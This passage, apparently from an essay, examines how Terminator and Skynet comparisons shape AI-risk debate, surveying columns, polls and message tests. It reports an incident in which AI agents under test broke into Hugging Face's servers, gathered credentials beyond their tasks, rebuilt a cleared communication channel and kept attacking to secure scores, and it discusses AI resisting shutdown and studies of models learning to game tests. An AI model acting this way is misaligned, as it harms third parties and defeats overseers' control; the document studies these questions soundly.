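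The article describes Skynet as viewing humanity as a threat, but its summary of *Terminator 2* omits people's attempt to switch Skynet off. Readers who knew the film only from this article would not learn that people had given Skynet a reason for this view.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that took dangerous actions "that no human directed", and calls the incident a warning shot. But it gives cheating as a main cause, with no sign of hostility or fear of being switched off. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. In many cases the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the required answer, because they had read that the answer alone might not count. The extra attacks did not improve their scores. This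 is very like Soares's broom, which is never certain that the cauldron is full. Some agents came closest to Skynet when they stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, an example of instrumental convergence.

Some sceptics didn't accept the incident as a warning. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's statement was "very obviously a PR announcement first". He has a point about the tone, since the statement dwells on how capable the models are, but that doesn't show that the company staged or welcomed the break-in. The victim had already published its own account and gone to the police. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena by late August.

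Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, collected other dismissals from social media. One user wrote that the system wasn't sentient and had simply learned from "Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". That user blamed fiction for the machine's behaviour rather than for the audience's fears. The journalist replied that if stories about rogue AI can make AI go rogue, people should worry more. OpenAI's findings suggest a more mundane explanation. During training, agents had sometimes received rewards for getting round the limits of their environment, which may have taught them to do it again.

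### The argument about present harms

Most of the real cases that Kellman and Bahr compare with the films are about war. The Israeli military's Lavender system ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants, and one Reddit user responded to the news by saying that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name. In 2016 Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the phrase "the Terminator conundrum" to describe machines that can make life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules.

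These cases complicate the claim that the films distract people from what AI is already doing. Here the films gave people a way to talk about present harm, much as Lawrence and Bryson had hoped. The films help less with Bryson's other concerns, because they don't show bots swaying elections, and a biased or intrusive system that never kills anyone doesn't look like Skynet.

The argument about distraction also depends on the argument about plausibility. If an AI takeover can't happen, any attention it gets is wasted. If it might happen, people have to divide their attention between it and present harms, and they can't decide how from a list of present harms alone, however long. Experiments are needed to determine whether fear of one reduces concern about the other.

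The cryptographer Matthew Green put the sceptical view more rudely in 2023, when he divided the AI safety community into people with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and people who "saw Terminator too many times". Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, replied that experts and the public both judge a new problem by whatever examples come to mind. History has few examples of the world nearly ending, especially because of a new technology, so people use fictional ones. He was surprised that people didn't mention the Terminator more often. Drezner's explanation makes the habit look less foolish, but it also partly supports Green's view, because the example that comes to mind most easily may not be a good one. Neither of them shows whether the fear is justified, since people could have got it from a film and still be right.

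### The films as a reason for calm

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 revived the subject. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%.

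Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, answered in October that extinction was a story the AI industry had imposed on everyone else. He said the companies had exploited a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines, and a political and cultural debate that is poorly equipped to question technologists. He complained that the press had hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. Ball blames the companies more than the films, which only prepared the audience. His account may explain why people accept such warnings too readily, but the warnings could still be correct. Ball himself mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers and who found Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". A company's interest in seeming powerful doesn't easily explain why people quit to criticise it.

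Greenhut's column for the R Street Institute makes a stranger use of the films, as part of an argument against regulating AI. He says that a report listing 1,664 incidents in 2026 in which people lost control of an AI system reads like the scene just before Skynet becomes self-aware. He adds that nobody in the films could pull the plug because there was no single plug to pull, and that when one system was gone another soon replaced it. Both details come from the sequels. He concludes that legislators who struggle to modernise a motor vehicle department have no chance of controlling AI, and that regulation will only hold back its benefits. Yglesias drew the opposite lesson from the same feature of the story, that people need to get the design right first.

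The conservative columnist Rich Lowry (2026), in *Will AI destroy humanity?*, disagrees with Greenhut about the plug but also wants people to calm down. Skynet could attack because people had put it in charge of nuclear weapons, and Lowry thinks we are unlikely to be so foolish after seeing how the film ends. This is an odd argument for a sceptic, because it credits the film with helping to prevent the disaster. It also assumes that an AI would have to be given the weapons, but OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's servers without being given access. Nuclear weapons are presumably much better protected, but keeping an AI from controlling them still depends on security as well as good sense. Lowry partly recognises this when he says people will need to protect weapons and biological laboratories from "AI-enabled cyberattacks", but he thinks the problem is years away.

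He then argues that an AI without physical agency could "presumably be unplugged or contained". He adds in brackets that Skynet decided people were a threat only after they tried to deactivate it. The two remarks are consistent if Skynet could resist effectively only because it had missiles. But the aside is the strongest objection to his remedy, and he doesn't answer it. Instrumental convergence gives such a system a reason to hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere, which it could do without missiles.

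The July incident gives Lowry some support. OpenAI was able to stop the models once it decided to, and it then deactivated the one mainly responsible. But it was slow to decide, whereas the operators in *Terminator 2* notice the problem the same day. According to Axios, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call judged that the test could continue. OpenAI cleared out the channel the agents were using to communicate, but they had rebuilt it by 8 July, and the company only began to stop the test runs on 19 July. In Harry Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), an employee says that models under evaluation ran on a system without monitoring by default.

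Lowry's last argument is that even on an alarmist view, a deal with China to slow down couldn't be trusted, and "we'd still get Skynet, only with Chinese characteristics". Yglesias had used the same rivalry to argue for research on safe AI. Lowry doesn't have to believe in Skynet to argue this way, since he grants the alarmists' premise only for the sake of argument. But that premise applies to American AI as well. If Skynet is dangerous because its makers can't control it, building it first is no protection. Lowry also says that people will need AI to defend them against malicious AI, which is close to what the researcher in Yglesias's sample conversation tells the man he meets. But the researcher thinks somebody has to find out how to make the defensive system safe, while Lowry assumes it will be.

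Yglesias, Greenhut and Lowry all know the plot, but they reach different conclusions because each adds a claim that isn't in the films. Yglesias adds that a research programme might succeed, Greenhut that governments are incompetent, and Lowry that people will keep control of the missiles. A safety advocate who brings up Skynet still has to argue about how likely such a system is and what would stop it, and a listener who remembers the story as well as Lowry does may already have other answers.

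## What is known about the effect of such stories

Safety advocates and sceptics have argued about the *Terminator* comparison mostly from their own conversations. In 2022 a commenter in the forum discussion of skluug's post asked for tests of how listeners respond. Nobody has yet published an experiment comparing people who hear that AI risk is like *Terminator* with people who hear that it isn't. Existing studies address separate parts of the dispute: whether people already think of AI through films, whether such stories worry them, whether that worry displaces other worries, and whether any of this affects policy.

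### What people already have in mind

Yglesias was right that such stories reach many people. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. The paper's own survey, from July 2019, covered 10,005 people in eight countries. Of these, 40% had learned something about AI from films and TV shows, nearly as many as from television reports (42%) or social media (45%). Only 13% had learned about it from using products that contain it.

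But people who have seen a film don't necessarily think of it when someone mentions AI. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. A quarter of the 622 descriptions mentioned robots. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. Six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because the question contained its title.

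Results were similar after ChatGPT appeared. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." and analysed 11,790 answers. About 10% compared AI to a tool, 10% to a brain, 9% to a search engine and 8% to a robot. The Terminator was only one of the robots people had in mind. The question was about how AI works, which favours comparisons to things like calculators. If it had been about what AI might do to humanity, more people would presumably have thought of Skynet.

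Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) write in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that decades of science fiction have reinforced the habit of treating AI as if it had a human-like mind. That is plausible, but recent changes in how people describe AI seem to come more from using chatbots than from watching films. In the answers that Cheng and colleagues collected, comparisons that made AI seem human became 34% more common over the period, and the answers also became warmer. People increasingly likened AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant.

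So a speaker can expect most listeners to recognise *Terminator*, but shouldn't assume they are already picturing it. Someone who opens by saying that AI risk is nothing like the film may be the first to bring it up. In Yglesias's sample conversation, the listener raises the film, so the researcher has to address it.

### Whether the stories raise concern

In 2019, Cave and colleagues described eight ideas about AI to people. The one closest to Skynet was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". It was familiar to 44% of respondents, concerned 45% and excited 7%. While 30% thought it likely to come true, 16% thought it unlikely. The description doesn't mention war or hostile machines, so people could worry about it without thinking of a film, and the survey can't show where their worry came from.

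The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a January poll in which 36% of US voters called AI a big threat, 35% concerning, 21% intriguing and 8% exciting. The two negative answers total 71%, up from 55% of the institute's sample in 2024, though the institute warns against making too much of the comparison. If the rise is real, the *Terminator* films are a poor explanation for it, because people knew them just as well in 2024.

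The nearest thing to an experiment on the films themselves is a study of attitudes to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published it in 2018 and describe it in Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards. If a reminder of the films frightens people, the first half should have been more opposed to the weapons. Young and Carpenter found no significant difference, and calling the weapons "killer robots" had no significant effect either. With 500 people in each half, such a test will usually detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, so they could have missed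 a smaller effect.

They did find that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and that the reminder strengthened this opposition. The first result may only mean that keen viewers differ from other people in ways unrelated to films. The second is harder to dismiss because the researchers decided who got the reminder, but it applies only to the most devoted viewers in the sample.

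This result is evidence against the theory that films created the public's fear of AI. It also suggests that mentioning Skynet may not do much by itself, because the casual viewers Yglesias wants to reach are the ones who didn't react. The experiment doesn't test his full advice, though, because nobody told the respondents which part of the film to take seriously, or why.

An earlier survey by Carpenter had a similar result. Support for a campaign to ban autonomous weapons didn't change when the question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", though she thought the phrase did affect media coverage.

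People's views on these weapons can still change. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who disagreed with Carpenter about survey methods, replied in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that support rises when a survey presents the weapons as more necessary. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who thought of crime as a virus infecting their city preferred rehabilitation, while people who thought of it as a beast preferred punishment. Nobody has tested whether Skynet works in the same way. If it does, it might mainly affect which remedies seem sensible rather than how frightened people are, and the complaint that the films suggest the wrong remedies would matter more than the complaint that they look silly.

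### Tests of AI-risk messages

Since 2025, several groups have tested messages about AI risk on the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last, behind those about weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk ranked fourth.

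The method ranks messages against one another but doesn't measure whether any of them persuades people, so a message about extinction could rank last and still work. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that *Terminator* and similar stories help audiences understand catastrophic risk but leave them feeling that an AI takeover belongs with superhero villains. Piper feared something similar, but the comparison of the 18 messages didn't test this claim.

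They collected their answers in October 2025, nine months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held just after that incident, in which participants rated a script as they listened to it. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, in late July, the script supported the case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and the firm says risks they had regarded as conjecture now seemed real.

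The second script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like "science fiction" and "Hollywood". Participants responded by naming films and series themselves, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible* and *Terminator*.

This is the closest anyone has come to testing skluug's advice to admit that the idea sounds crazy and then stick to it. The admission at least didn't ruin the script. But Engagious changed several things at once, and the real incident probably explains most of the script's effect. Focus groups are also small, and no group heard about the incident without the mention of Hollywood. The result fits the view that a film is more useful for describing a real event than as a substitute for one.

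### Whether worry about extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say that such warnings distract people from what AI is doing now, and some of the experts interviewed in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* agreed. Researchers have tested this claim directly, unlike most claims in this dispute.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 people. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and the UK. Participants saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group saw none. Everyone then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were, and how much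 they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk modestly raised concern about it. On a five-point scale, people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, which was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

If the warnings were a distraction, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. In the first experiment it rose slightly, by 0.18 points. The second provides the best evidence for distraction. People in it rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the result was just short of significance after correction. The third and largest experiment didn't reproduce this drop, and the rating rose by a negligible 0.11 points. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing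 immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

Hoes summed this up online as people putting current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom", a phrase that *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* criticised as totally inappropriate. The phrase also describes the experiment poorly, because participants read headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, not scenes from a film. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern straight after people had read the headlines, and a two-hour film might have a different or longer-lasting effect.

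A person can also rate every danger highly, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The experiments make it unlikely that hearing about extinction leaves ordinary people indifferent to bias or lost jobs, but they don't show whether officials and funders neglect those problems as a result. The public already seems worried about jobs. In the 2019 UK survey, the idea that machines would replace people in work and relationships was the best known of the eight, and it worried more people than the idea that machines would become more powerful than us. More recently, Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* reported that half the British public expected job losses from AI to do more economic damage than a normal recession.

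### From films to policy

The evidence only partly supports the precedent skluug borrowed from Toby Ord, that two asteroid films coincided with political support for asteroid defence. The timing fits, since *Deep Impact* opened in May 1998 and *Armageddon* in July, and NASA committed that year to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years. It set up an office for the work in July. But Congress had been asking NASA about the problem since 1990, and a House committee asked for a plan to catalogue these asteroids in 1994, around the time that fragments of a comet hit Jupiter. In March 1998, two months before the first film, newspapers reported that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, a scare that lasted about a day. The films can't have started the effort, but they may have made it easier to approve a plan that astronomers had been promoting for years.

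Trippenbach and colleagues credit another film, *The Day After* (1983), with affecting both opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. They think it worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This explanation doesn't fit the asteroid films well, since nobody had lived through an asteroid strike on a city either. In both cases, though, experts broadly agreed that the danger was real, and officials could take specific action against it. Safety advocates who hope *Terminator* will have a similar effect have less expert agreement behind them and less specific action to offer officials.

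A film about AI has reached a president in at least one documented case. In October 2023, when Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said the film had given Biden more to worry about.

The anecdote shows that a blockbuster can reach the person who signs the order and that his staff weren't embarrassed to say so, but not that the order would have been different without the film. According to the same report, Biden had also seen fake AI images of himself and learned about voice cloning, and the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July, the month the film came out. Reed presented the film as adding to a concern Biden already had.

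People who work on autonomous weapons tell similar stories. The Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, the author of a book on such weapons, who was "continually struck" by the Terminator films' influence on the debate and wondered whether people would fear the weapons if the films didn't exist. Young and Carpenter's experiment suggests that most of the public would still fear them. Specialists may be more like the devoted viewers in that experiment, or they may find the film a convenient shorthand.

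A film that gets an official's attention may still be a poor guide to what to do next. Slaughter, in *The Wrath of Khong*, a paper for the US Air Force's university press, concluded that science fiction could help people explore imaginary future wars but, unlike comparisons with history, didn't help them judge what was at stake in a policy or whether it would succeed. Consistent with this, Yglesias, Greenhut and Lowry drew three different policies from one plot.

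The focus groups also give reason to doubt how much the comparison matters for policy. Engagious found that participants supported all six of the safety measures it described, including incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some conservative men feared that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself, which was Yglesias's objection to a ban, but most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

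### Hostile AI in the training data

The 2022 exchange was about how these stories affect people, but they might also affect AI systems. Developers train language models on text that includes film plots, fans' discussions of Skynet and warnings from safety advocates. A model that learns from this text that AIs turn on their makers might be more likely to do so itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about AI behaving well cut their score on a measure of misalignment from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns such a model into an assistant reduced these differences but didn't remove them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic had reported that a model trained on invented documents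 about an AI that games its tests began to game tests more often, although the documents didn't show how to do it.

These experiments used large numbers of documents written for the purpose, and the models were small by current standards. One more speech that mentions Skynet adds almost nothing to four decades of writing about the films. Disavowing the comparison wouldn't help, since a careful account of how a real AI might deceive its makers is also a story about hostile AI, and perhaps a more instructive one. If the effect matters in practice, adding stories in which AI behaves well is probably a better remedy. Yglesias wanted a film of *The Caves of Steel* for human audiences, but its robot detective, who works loyally with a human partner, would also be a good example for a language model.
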